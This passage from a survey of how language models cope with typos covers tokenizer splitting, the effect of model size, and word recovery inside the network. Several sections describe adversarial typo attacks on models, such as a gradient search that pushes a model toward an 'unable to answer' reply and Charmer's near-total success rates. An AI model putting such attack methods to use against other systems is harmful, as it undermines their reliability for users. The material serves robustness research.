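Li and colleagues explain the low similarity scores for intact damage with a distinction that Hofmann and colleagues drew in 2021. A model can look up the meaning of a word that has its own token (the storage route), but it has to combine the meanings of several tokens when a word is split (the computation route). A typo in "tasty" makes the stored vector unavailable, and the model has had little training in computing the same meaning from "ta", "aa" and "sty". Tokenizers reserve whole-word tokens mainly for common words, so typos can be especially disruptive in the words a model has seen most often.

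Longer words tend to lose less of their meaning when a larger piece survives. "Phenomenall" still contains the token "phenomena" and was among the least damaged examples, while "genial" with a long run of a's kept only "gen" and was among the most damaged.

Added tokens can do harm even if all the original ones survive. In one tweet, "warm" was written with many extra m's, and the tokenizer kept "warm" but added 19 copies of "mm" and a single "m". This was among the worst examples of additive damage, which had 8.7 added tokens on average, while the best examples had one each. BERT's similarity score was higher when the added tokens came at the end of a word (0.70) than when they came between its original tokens (0.59).

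The probe tested only BERT-style models and gave them words in isolation, so it doesn't show how much of a misspelled word's meaning a model could recover from context.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

The other prediction, that models with different tokenizers should react differently to the same typos, is hard to test with existing models because they also differ in training and design. The fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues released in December 2025 largely avoid this problem. They all have the same architecture, about a billion parameters excluding embeddings, and the same training mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Any token shared by two tokenizers started with the same embedding in both models.

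The models answered simple multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", before and after speakers of the language altered the questions. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for seven of the tokenizers. "All noise" also includes keyboard errors, misread scans, deleted characters and missing spaces.

| Tokenizer | How it splits "doctro" | English typos | All noise in English |
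|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doct, ro | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | doct, ro | 18% | 14% |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, r, o | 17% | 14% |
| Multilingual BERT | doc, ##tro | 11% | 18% |
| Tekken | doct, ro | 11% | 14% |
| Aya | doct, ro | 10% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | do, ct, ro | 8% | 15% |

ByT5, which reads bytes, had no clear advantage on English typos. It lost 17%, slightly more than the 15% average for all fourteen models. It compared better with the other models across the five languages, where it tied for the smallest average loss from noise, at 18%.

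The GPT-4o, GPT-2, Tekken and Aya tokenizers split "doctro" identically, but their models lost between 10% and 24% on English typos. One word can't represent the whole test, but the example suggests that robustness depends on more than where the tokenizer splits a word.

Chance may explain some of the smaller differences between tokenizers. Three models trained with the Llama tokenizer from different random starting values had losses from English noise of 9% to 14%, while the range across all fourteen tokenizers was 10% to 19%. The amount of training text seems a less likely explanation. When four of the models trained on the same text instead of the same number of tokens, their average loss over all kinds of alteration stayed at about 24%.

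The tokenizer's effect was much clearer for text in unusual Unicode styles, such as circled or superscript letters. The average model lost 53% of its accuracy on this text. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which first converts these characters to plain letters, lost only 11%. A tokenizer's cleaning step can therefore make a large difference, although this result provides little evidence about typos made of ordinary letters.

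Typos can also cause errors without splitting any words. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models answer incorrectly, although both words are single tokens. The model receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning and has to detect from context that it doesn't fit.

The model with the smallest average drop in accuracy across all kinds of alteration used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it tends to split a word the same way every time, while many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. But this model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The tokenizers differ in several ways, so the comparison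 can't show which feature caused the smaller drop.

The researchers also tested byte-level models that others had trained. A one-billion-parameter version of Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer lost 6% to English noise, the same as the average for the 20 pretrained models in that comparison. Bolmo-1B, another byte-level model, lost 23%, more than any of the fourteen controlled models. These results show that reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't isolate its effect because the models were trained differently.

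### How many tokens one edit changes

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares the effects of changing a character and deleting a word. It measures each edit by token-edit distance, which is edit distance counted in tokens instead of characters. For BERT, changing "boston" to "bosfon" has a token-edit distance of 3 because it replaces one token and adds two, while deleting "boston" has a distance of 1.

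Across five tokenizers, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The paper also gives ratios of 4 to 10, but those are for equal rates of noise, not single edits. In a sentence of 20 words and 110 characters, changing 10% of the characters takes 11 edits, while deleting 10% of the words takes two.

#### Models agree about missing words but not about typos

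Tao and colleagues then tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a single vector so that a program can compare meanings. They scored each model by how well its similarity ratings for pairs of sentences matched human ratings. The models kept 87% to 89% of their scores on unaltered text when 10% of words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced at random.

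To measure how much the models differed, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the retained scores by their mean and averaged the result over all noise levels. This spread was 2.2% for deleted words and 14.2% for changed characters. They attribute the difference to the tokenizers. Deleting a word removes its tokens, while each tokenizer splits a misspelled word differently.

The researchers also fitted a curve to each model's score at different noise levels:

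score kept = e^(−kε)

Here ε is the share of words or characters affected, and a higher k means a faster decline. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For changed characters, it was between 5.68 and 8.70, about four to six times as high. An English word and the space after it take up about six characters, so a text has about six times as many characters as words. By this rough calculation, changing one character did nearly as much harm as deleting a word.

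A weaker form of the same pattern appeared in 18 language models that generate text, including GPT-2 XL and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The effect of noise on next-token predictions varied between models, with a spread of 2.0% for deleted words, 4.8% for changed characters, and 4.6% to 5.5% for keyboard typos, swapped letters and scanning errors.

#### Is the tokenizer responsible for the differences?

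If tokenizers cause the disagreement about typos, models that share a tokenizer should respond more alike. The spread for changed characters was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, 8.6% among those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer, and 5.6% in a group based on MiniLM. But models that share a tokenizer are often similar in other ways. For example, the two MiniLM models in the study are six-layer and twelve-layer versions of the same design.

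Training also affects how similarly models respond. Tao and colleagues gave eight pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the same contrastive training, which moves the vectors of sentences with related meanings closer together. This reduced the spread between models from 14.3% to 2.8% for deleted words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for changed characters. The larger spread that remained for typos is what one would expect if it came from the tokenizers.

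Another experiment kept the share of changed characters the same but varied the segmentation damage by grouping the changes into blocks of one to twelve characters. Longer blocks concentrate the changes in fewer words. As the blocks grew, the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 per token, and the spread between the nine embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits the tokenizer explanation, although longer blocks also leave more words correctly spelled, which could make the models more alike for other reasons.

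#### The same training for CANINE and subword models

The most direct test used CANINE, a Google model that reads Unicode characters, so changing a letter changes only one character of its input. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE the same contrastive training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, then replaced 10% of the characters in the test sentences. CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the three subword models kept 49% to 55%, averaging 53%. When they deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to changed characters.

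CANINE also differed in design and pretraining, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, CANINE lost 30% of its score without any re-segmentation, compared with 47% for the average subword model, so segmentation damage would explain a little over a third of the subword models' loss. The rest would come from problems that affect any reader, such as the loss of letters that help identify the word.

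### When the same tokens do different amounts of harm

The damage doesn't depend only on how many tokens change. When Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token-edit distance, deleting words moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as changing characters. The fragments of a misspelled word evidently still carry some information about the original, while deleting the word removes it. Typos still do so much harm overall because each one changes several tokens.

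How much a model gets from the fragments may also depend on how it represents them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared two 124-million-parameter language models that used GPT-2's tokenizer. One had ordinary embeddings, which give the model no direct information about a token's spelling. The other built each token's embedding from its bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings started out with similar vectors.

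The test used 110 pairs of prompts, with and without a typo such as "capitla" for "capital". The model with byte-based embeddings did better on all four overall measures of robustness, including how often it predicted the same next token for both prompts. The test was small, but the difference can't come from the tokenizer, because both models used the same one and it split the misspelled words into the same fragments.

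## Whether larger models withstand typos better, 2021 to 2026

The third proposed remedy is to use a larger model. Even if the tokenizer splits a word into unhelpful fragments, a model with more parameters and more training might infer the word from the rest of the sentence. Larger models do usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy to random typos, but the advantage is modest and some model families don't show it. Adversaries who search thoroughly can fool a model with 7 billion parameters almost as often as they can fool BERT.

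### What a fair comparison needs

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways. GPT-4 is almost certainly far larger than BERT, but it also has a different tokenizer, design and training data, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of size. The best evidence comes from model families such as mT5, whose members share a tokenizer and training data and differ mainly in number of parameters. The source of the typos also matters, because results for random noise don't apply to adversarial edits, and typos chosen to fool one model will make it look worse than the others.

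Which model looks more robust can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, added real misspellings to XNLI, the multilingual inference task. The mT5 model with 300 million parameters fell from 69.08% to 64.60%, a loss of 4.48 points, or 6.5% of its original score. The model with 3 billion parameters lost more points but a smaller share of its score, falling from 86.04% to 80.90%, a loss of 5.14 points, or 6.0%.

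Neither figure accounts for guessing. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Without typos, the smaller model scored about 36 points above that level, and typos cut this margin by 12.5%. The larger model's margin was about 53 points, and typos cut it by 9.8%. The smaller model again looks more robust when errors are counted, because typos increased its errors by about 14% and the larger model's by 37%.

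The most useful of these measures for choosing a model is often accuracy on the misspelled text itself, where the larger model was 16 points ahead.

### AdvGLUE and the models of 2021

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, a set of difficult test questions, in 2021. It has 4,978 examples from five GLUE tasks, and 933 of the examples use TextBugger's typos. The rest include synonyms, rephrased sentences, added distracting text and questions that people wrote to trip up models. The table gives scores in percent. ELECTRA and DeBERTa are later models of the same general kind as BERT.

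| Model | Ordinary GLUE | All of AdvGLUE | Typos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 31.96 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 45.12 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 57.19 |
| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 67.94 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 67.61 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 74.87 |

ELECTRA was the best model on ordinary GLUE but the second worst on AdvGLUE. People found the typos much easier than the models did. Depending on the task, a single annotator agreed with the majority on 85% to 97% of the TextBugger examples. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers had dropped any example on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed.

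The models' low scores are also partly due to how the examples were selected. Wang and colleagues generated typos against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept only the examples that fooled all three. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table are separately trained copies, but they probably share most of the originals' weaknesses. BERT scored 31.96% on typos, well below the roughly 47% expected from guessing, which would be hard to explain if the researchers hadn't selected examples that fooled BERT.

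Wang and colleagues did not use ELECTRA to select the examples, and they take its low score as evidence that the examples expose weaknesses common to many models. Another reason for the low score may be that ELECTRA uses BERT's vocabulary, so it splits a typo into the same misleading fragments as BERT does.

AdvGLUE includes only one size of each model, so it can't show whether size helps. Its ranking doesn't follow parameter counts. ALBERT-XXLarge has fewer parameters than BERT-Large because its layers share them, yet it scored more than twice as high on typos. Training methods meant to make models more robust made little difference. RoBERTa scored between 53.23% and 58.03% on typos with the three methods tested, compared with 57.19% without them.

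### How well larger models know spelling

A larger subword model might learn more about how its tokens are spelled and so could better connect a misspelled word with the right one. Xue and colleagues compared mT5 with the byte-level ByT5 at five sizes on three tasks that depend on spelling. The models converted words to their pronunciations, rewrote South Asian words from Latin letters into their native scripts, and inflected words, such as changing "eat" to "ate" when instructed to use the past tense. The table gives the percentages of words with a wrong pronunciation, wrong characters in the rewritten words, and correct inflections.

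| Parameters | Pronunciation errors, mT5 | Pronunciation errors, ByT5 | Script errors, mT5 | Script errors, ByT5 | Correct inflections, mT5 | Correct inflections, ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million (Small) | 54.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 | 9.8 | 66.5 | 88.3 |
| 582 million (Base) | 46.2 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 70.9 | 89.3 |
| 1.23 billion (Large) | 43.5 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| 3.74 billion (XL) | 42.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 77.4 | 89.9 |
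| 12.9 billion (XXL) | 40.1 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 9.6 | 78.0 | 90.9 |

mT5 improved at every step, but its largest version still did much worse on all three tasks than the smallest ByT5. ByT5 gained little from size because it reads the letters directly and was already good at these tasks. Learning spelling through size is therefore possible but very inefficient. The inefficiency is greater than the parameter counts suggest, since the vocabulary takes up 85% of mT5-Small and only 16% of mT5-XXL. Outside the vocabulary, the network grew from about 45 million parameters to about 10.8 billion, roughly 240 times as many, and pronunciation errors fell by only about a quarter.

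These tasks contain no typos, and Xue and colleagues ran their noise experiments only on the Large models. Their closest comparison of sizes on messy text is TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, where ByT5 led mT5 by 11.3 points at the smallest size and by only 1.2 at the largest. ByT5 also lost its lead on ordinary GLUE questions, going from 4.9 points ahead to 0.6 behind. The narrowing gap on tweets may therefore be part of this general pattern, rather than a sign that big subword models learn to handle informal spelling.

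### BERT base and large, and GPT-2

The evidence on BERT's two main sizes is thin. Tao and colleagues tested sentence vectors from both, where a higher k means a faster decline. For changed characters, k was 12.91 for the base version and 24.21 for the large one, so the larger model was much more fragile. But they took these vectors straight from pretrained BERT, which had no training in comparing sentences, so the result doesn't show how the two sizes would compare after training on a task such as classifying reviews.

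The results were different for three pairs of models that did have such training. BGE, a sentence-embedding model built on BERT, comes in sizes of 110 million and 335 million parameters, and k was 8.70 for the smaller and 7.97 for the larger. For E5, a similar model with the same two sizes, k was 7.41 and 7.21. For the six-layer and twelve-layer versions of MiniLM, k was 8.38 and 8.34.

The larger model was slightly more robust in each comparison. According to the fitted curves, when 10% of characters are wrong, the larger BGE model keeps about 3 percentage points more of its clean score than the smaller one. The advantage is about 1 point for E5 and a fraction of a point for MiniLM. The smaller E5 model was more robust than the larger BGE model, so the choice between these two families mattered more than tripling the number of parameters.

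There is even less evidence on GPT-2. OpenAI released it in four sizes, but Tao and colleagues tested only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, so their results can't show how size affects GPT-2's response to typos.

### Real misspellings and models up to 13 billion parameters

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. When an edit replaced a word with one that differed by a single character, they treated the old word as a typo and the new one as its correction. They then trained nine models on clean text in six languages and put the misspellings into the test data, affecting between 9% and 15% of the words in XNLI. The table shows mT5's XNLI results, averaged over the languages. The last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

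| mT5 parameters | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Relative drop | Loss, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 69.08% | 4.48 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 580 million | 79.49% | 5.87 | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| 1 billion | 83.80% | 5.48 | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| 3 billion | 86.04% | 5.14 | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 13 billion | 87.25% | 4.37 | 5.0% | 8.1% |

Among models with at least 580 million parameters, larger ones lost less by every measure in the table. The trend was stronger in English, where the loss fell from 10.20 points at 580 million parameters to 5.25 at 13 billion. The smallest model doesn't fit this trend when the loss is measured in points, but after adjusting for guessing, it was about as fragile as the next size up.

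This is some of the clearest evidence that size helps, because the models share a tokenizer and the misspellings came from real writers. However, some of the listed misspellings are real words used in the wrong place, such as the French "veut" in a sentence that needs "veux". These mistakes of grammar or meaning may cause no segmentation damage.

The differences were smaller when averaged over XNLI, name recognition and the classification of spoken requests. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 2.27 points, the 300-million-parameter model lost 2.47, and the other three lost between 2.64 and 2.95. The paper calls the smallest model the most vulnerable, but by these averages it was the second most robust.

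Falcon and BLOOM have about 7 billion parameters each, but they lost more on average (3.67 and 4.27 points, respectively) than any version of mT5. The researchers suggest that mT5 benefited from more training text, and that Falcon and BLOOM are at a disadvantage in tasks like name recognition because of their design. Both read from left to right, so they can't use the words after a name when they label it.

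The figures for single tasks support the second explanation better than a general weakness with typos. On XNLI in English, Falcon lost 6.09 points, BLOOM 7.06 and the 3-billion-parameter mT5 7.01. But Falcon and BLOOM did unusually badly on name recognition, where the researchers used simulated keyboard errors instead of real ones because their Wikipedia list contained few names. Falcon and BLOOM also each have results for only four of the six languages, so their averages give more weight to English, which had the largest losses on XNLI.

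### Models that answer from a prompt

Later studies tested models that answer questions from a prompt, without task-specific training. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and also tested Mistral 7B, its larger counterpart Mixtral, and GPT-4 Turbo. One task was to unscramble words, such as turning "nad" back into "and". The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on both short and long words, but both models struggled with words of more than twelve letters.

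The researchers then added noise to questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, mathematics and programming. The heaviest noise had a 30% chance of adding, deleting or replacing characters, far above the rate of normal typing errors. Every model's performance clearly suffered, whatever its size. When the noise only shuffled nearby letters within words, GPT-4 Turbo kept most of its accuracy. Shuffling keeps all the letters, while the heavier noise destroys some of the information a reader would need, and a larger model can't always recover it from context.

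*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic typos in 12 languages. Its typo-generating program follows each language's keyboard layout, makes errors more often in longer words, and swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers alone because changing one could change the correct answer.

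They tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on reading, reasoning, mathematics and translation. The table shows average results for the versions trained to follow instructions, with about one typo per ten words. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Score with typos | Relative drop | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
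| Gemma, 1 billion | 21.46 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 48.50 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 59.11 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 16.30 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 29.16 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 36.82 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 27.86 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 44.50 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 47.19 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Gemma's relative drop fell from 9.9% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest, but both lost almost the same number of points. The relative drop shrank because the clean score rose from about 24 to about 61. The same is true of OLMo. The larger models' advantage could still be real, since a small model that is already close to guessing on multiple-choice questions can't lose much more. But with typos, a user of the large model loses about as many correct answers as a user of the small one. Qwen showed no steady benefit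 from size by either measure.

The damage from typos also differs widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Across all three sizes, the Gemma models scored slightly higher in English with typos (57.5) than without (56.4), but in Russian they lost 11.9% of their score. A typo in every tenth word evidently does little harm in English, so a test in English alone might show no effect of size because there was hardly any damage for a larger model to reduce.

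Zhao and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen 3 on the 2025 and 2026 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, translated into several languages. The larger models generally withstood typos better, but heavy noise still noticeably lowered the scores of all three. With only 60 problems per language, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the result.

The kind of typo can matter as much as the size of the model. With about seven typos for every ten words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of school mathematics problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout, and 12.0% when they didn't. The researchers think realistic typos do less harm because models have seen similar ones in their training text. Studies that replace letters at random may therefore exaggerate the harm done by ordinary users' mistakes.

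### Larger models' predictions don't shift less

Tao and colleagues looked for an effect of size in 18 language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They didn't count correct answers. Instead, they compared each model's probabilities for the next token before and after adding noise. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. They fitted this curve to the agreement that remained:

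1 − JS = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here ε is again the noise level and k the rate of decline, and A sets how far the agreement eventually falls. If A is 0.6, for example, the agreement levels off at 0.4.

For changed characters, the rank correlation between a model's size and A was 0.24 (p = 0.33), so the test gives no sign that size helps. For deleted words, the correlation was −0.66 (p = 0.01), so the predictions of larger models tended to shift less.

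Larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models generally shifted more. With 10% of characters replaced, JS was 0.306 at 3 billion parameters, 0.318 at 7 billion, 0.350 at 14 billion, 0.363 at 32 billion and 0.362 at 72 billion. In the versions without instruction tuning, JS fell from 0.285 at 1.5 billion to 0.266 at 7 billion. GPT-2's largest version had a JS of 0.334, noticeably worse than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size, so newer training or a newer design, rather than size, seems to have helped.

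A model's probabilities can shift more without producing more wrong answers, because the model can become less certain of the right answer and still choose it. A model that starts out very certain also has more room to shift. This may be why Tao and colleagues found no benefit from size, while studies that counted correct answers usually found one.

Their own accuracy figures show a small benefit from size that disappears under heavy noise. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on clean film reviews. With 10% of characters replaced, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 79% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 91% to 83%. With 30% replaced, the smaller model scored 57% and the larger one 55%. The comparison isn't exact, because they retrained the whole of the smaller model but only a small add-on to the larger one.

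### When an adversary chooses the typos

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, attacked models that reason step by step before answering. Their white-box attack uses gradients to find the most influential words in a question. It then makes a batch of altered questions, each with one new typo in one of these words, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." This reply is a general target that pushes the model away from a useful answer, and the model doesn't need to give it. Each repetition adds another typo, up to eight.

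The attack can introduce neighbouring-key errors, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces between words. It added extra spaces most often, so its results don't measure the effect of misspelling alone.

Four randomly placed typos lowered the average score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's original Gemma on three reasoning tests only from 45.3% to 45.0%. Four typos chosen by the attack lowered it to 37.0%. The table compares this model with the 2-billion-parameter version after eight edits chosen by the attack. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

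| Test | Gemma 2B | Relative drop | Gemma 7B | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.1% to 4.6% | 70% | 39.9% to 23.1% | 42% |
| BBH | 29.6% to 16.4% | 45% | 42.4% to 31.3% | 26% |
| MMLU | 34.1% to 22.6% | 34% | 53.5% to 41.8% | 22% |

The larger model had a smaller relative drop on all three tests, although it lost more points on the mathematics problems. This suggests that size can help against adversarial edits too, at least when the attacker tries a limited number of typos.

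Gan and colleagues couldn't run the attack on every model, so they built a benchmark called R2ATA from the questions they had altered to make Mistral 7B answer incorrectly, and tested other models on it. After eight edits, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chat model, lost 27% of its mathematics score and the 33-billion-parameter version lost 41%. On the other two tests, their relative drops were within 2 points of each other. The two versions are based on different generations of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

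OpenAI's models showed a clearer difference. On samples of 100 questions per test, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT fell from 72% to 58% on mathematics, while GPT-4 fell from 88% to 81%. On BBH and MMLU, GPT-3.5 lost about 10 points and GPT-4 lost 4. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on a model with human-level comprehension. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose these typos to fool Mistral, and typos chosen to fool GPT-4 might lower its scores more.

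A more thorough search removed most of a larger model's advantage in tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They ran the fast version of Charmer on Llama 2-Chat, which has 7 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as the BERT model they also attacked. The table gives the attack success rates. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.

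| Task and attack | BERT | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 50.82% |
| Film reviews, TextBugger | 68.49% | 41.89% |
| Film reviews, Charmer | 100% | 95.47% |
| QNLI, DeepWordBug | 71.57% | 49.93% |
| QNLI, TextBugger | 75.77% | 58.92% |
| QNLI, Charmer | 94.69% | 93.51% |
| RTE, DeepWordBug | 65.67% | 50.97% |
| RTE, TextBugger | 74.13% | 79.61% |
| RTE, Charmer | 89.55% | 97.10% |

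Charmer fooled both Llama 2 and BERT almost every time, although Llama 2 looks far more robust when judged by DeepWordBug alone. Charmer needed slightly more edits per film review for Llama 2, an average of 2.55 compared with 1.74 for BERT. Its search on Llama 2 was lighter than on BERT. To save time, it tried edits only inside the most important tokens, so the full attack might have succeeded more often.

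The table can't isolate the effect of size because Llama 2 answered from a prompt, BERT had been trained for each task, and the two have different tokenizers. But 7 billion parameters and much more training text didn't protect Llama 2 from a few well-chosen character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report success rates above 95% for both Llama 2 and Vicuna 7B, although Llama 2's rate on QNLI was slightly below that.

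### Frontier models in 2026

These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model of known size they include has 72 billion parameters, and the most capable closed models are GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2023. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that later generations handle typos better, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

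Alexander and colleagues' 2026 tests of ChatGPT and Gemini don't fill this gap, because they used look-alike characters instead of ordinary typos.

Closed models are difficult to test as thoroughly as Llama 2 because their developers release only the generated text or a few of the model's probabilities. Charmer compares the probabilities that a model gives to the right and wrong answers. Tao and colleagues left out closed models because they needed the probability of every possible next token.

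## How models recover words from fragments, and training that helps

GPT-4's tokenizer splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces, yet the model still solved most of a set of school mathematics problems after Gan and colleagues made eight character edits to each. Those pieces must become usable as words again somewhere inside the network. Since 2021, researchers have studied where and how this happens, and what kinds of training improve it.

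Much of this research uses retokenization, which splits an unchanged string into valid tokens other than the ones the tokenizer would choose. A typo changes the string as well as the tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of retokenization and an example of a typo.

| Version | Text | Tokens |
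|---|---|---|
| Usual | young | young |
| Retokenized | young | y, oung |
| Typo | youneg | you, neg |

Both altered versions of "young" have two tokens. To recover the word from "y" and "oung", a model only has to know how the tokens are spelled and join them. Joining "you" and "neg" gives "youneg", which isn't a word, so the model also has to work out which letter doesn't belong. A model could be perfect at joining tokens and still be bad at correcting spelling, so a good score on retokenized text doesn't prove that it can handle typos.

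### What embeddings reveal about spelling

A model needs information about how its tokens are spelled before it can join them into words, but it receives only a number for each token. In *Models in a Spelling Bee* (2021), Itzhak and Levy trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. The network correctly spelled up to a third of the vocabulary from the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

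Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?*, trained classifiers on an easier task: predicting from a token's embedding whether the token contains a particular letter, such as the a in "cat". The classifiers did well on embeddings from several models, and generally better on those from larger models.

Models probably learn part of what they know about how tokens are spelled from related words that share no tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words appear in similar contexts, and knowing how tokens are spelled helps a model relate such pairs instead of learning each one separately.

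A model doesn't necessarily use the information in its embeddings. Itzhak and Levy also gave a model its tokens' spellings before training, but it learned to predict text at almost the same rate as it did without them.

*From Tokens to Words*, by Kaplan and colleagues, found that a model combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word at the last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. This worked for arbitrary splits, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and for some typos. But as Tsuji and colleagues point out, the inputs were isolated words, so the tests couldn't show how much a model relies on the rest of a sentence.

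### Reading text one character at a time

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with whole questions retokenized using either random splits or one token per character. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
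| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These scores are surprisingly high, given that the models' training text almost always used the standard segmentation. Finer splits generally did more harm. All three models did better when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked an option, perhaps because their own output used the standard segmentation, which gave them some normal text to build on.

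The unusual tokens improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received text as single characters. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left, so that a million became "1", "000", "000" instead of "100", "000", "0".

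#### Why base models write nonsense

A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models a question split into single characters, the replies were barely readable. One began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on to mention guests, the subject of the question. At best, 32% of the words in these replies were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words.

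Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. To find out which part mattered, the researchers trained several versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With the normal chat format, 78.6% of the words in its replies were on the list. When they removed the markers between instruction and response, the share fell to 7.0%. A plain template with "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the chat format, so the model apparently needs to learn that its reply is a separate piece of writing.

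The researchers' explanation is that base models recognise the words but treat the odd tokens as misspellings. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, and badly spelled text usually continues with more bad spelling. A model trained on conversations learns to answer in clean prose whatever the question looks like.

Two tests on Llama 3.1 support this. When asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. When asked to tell a misspelled word from a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to guessing. The second result is weaker evidence, since a model might also score near 50% because it is bad at this kind of question.

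### Rebuilding the word in the early layers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the usual tokens inside the network. They gave three models multiple-choice questions as single characters and examined the hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces at each position. They compared every hidden state with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. The recovery score of a layer is

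R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

Here T is the set of tokens the tokenizer would normally produce for the question, and P is the set of all matches in that layer. If a question normally has 20 different tokens and 15 of them appear among the matches, R is 75%.

The table gives the highest score in any layer and the accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Tokens recovered | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, single characters |
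|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

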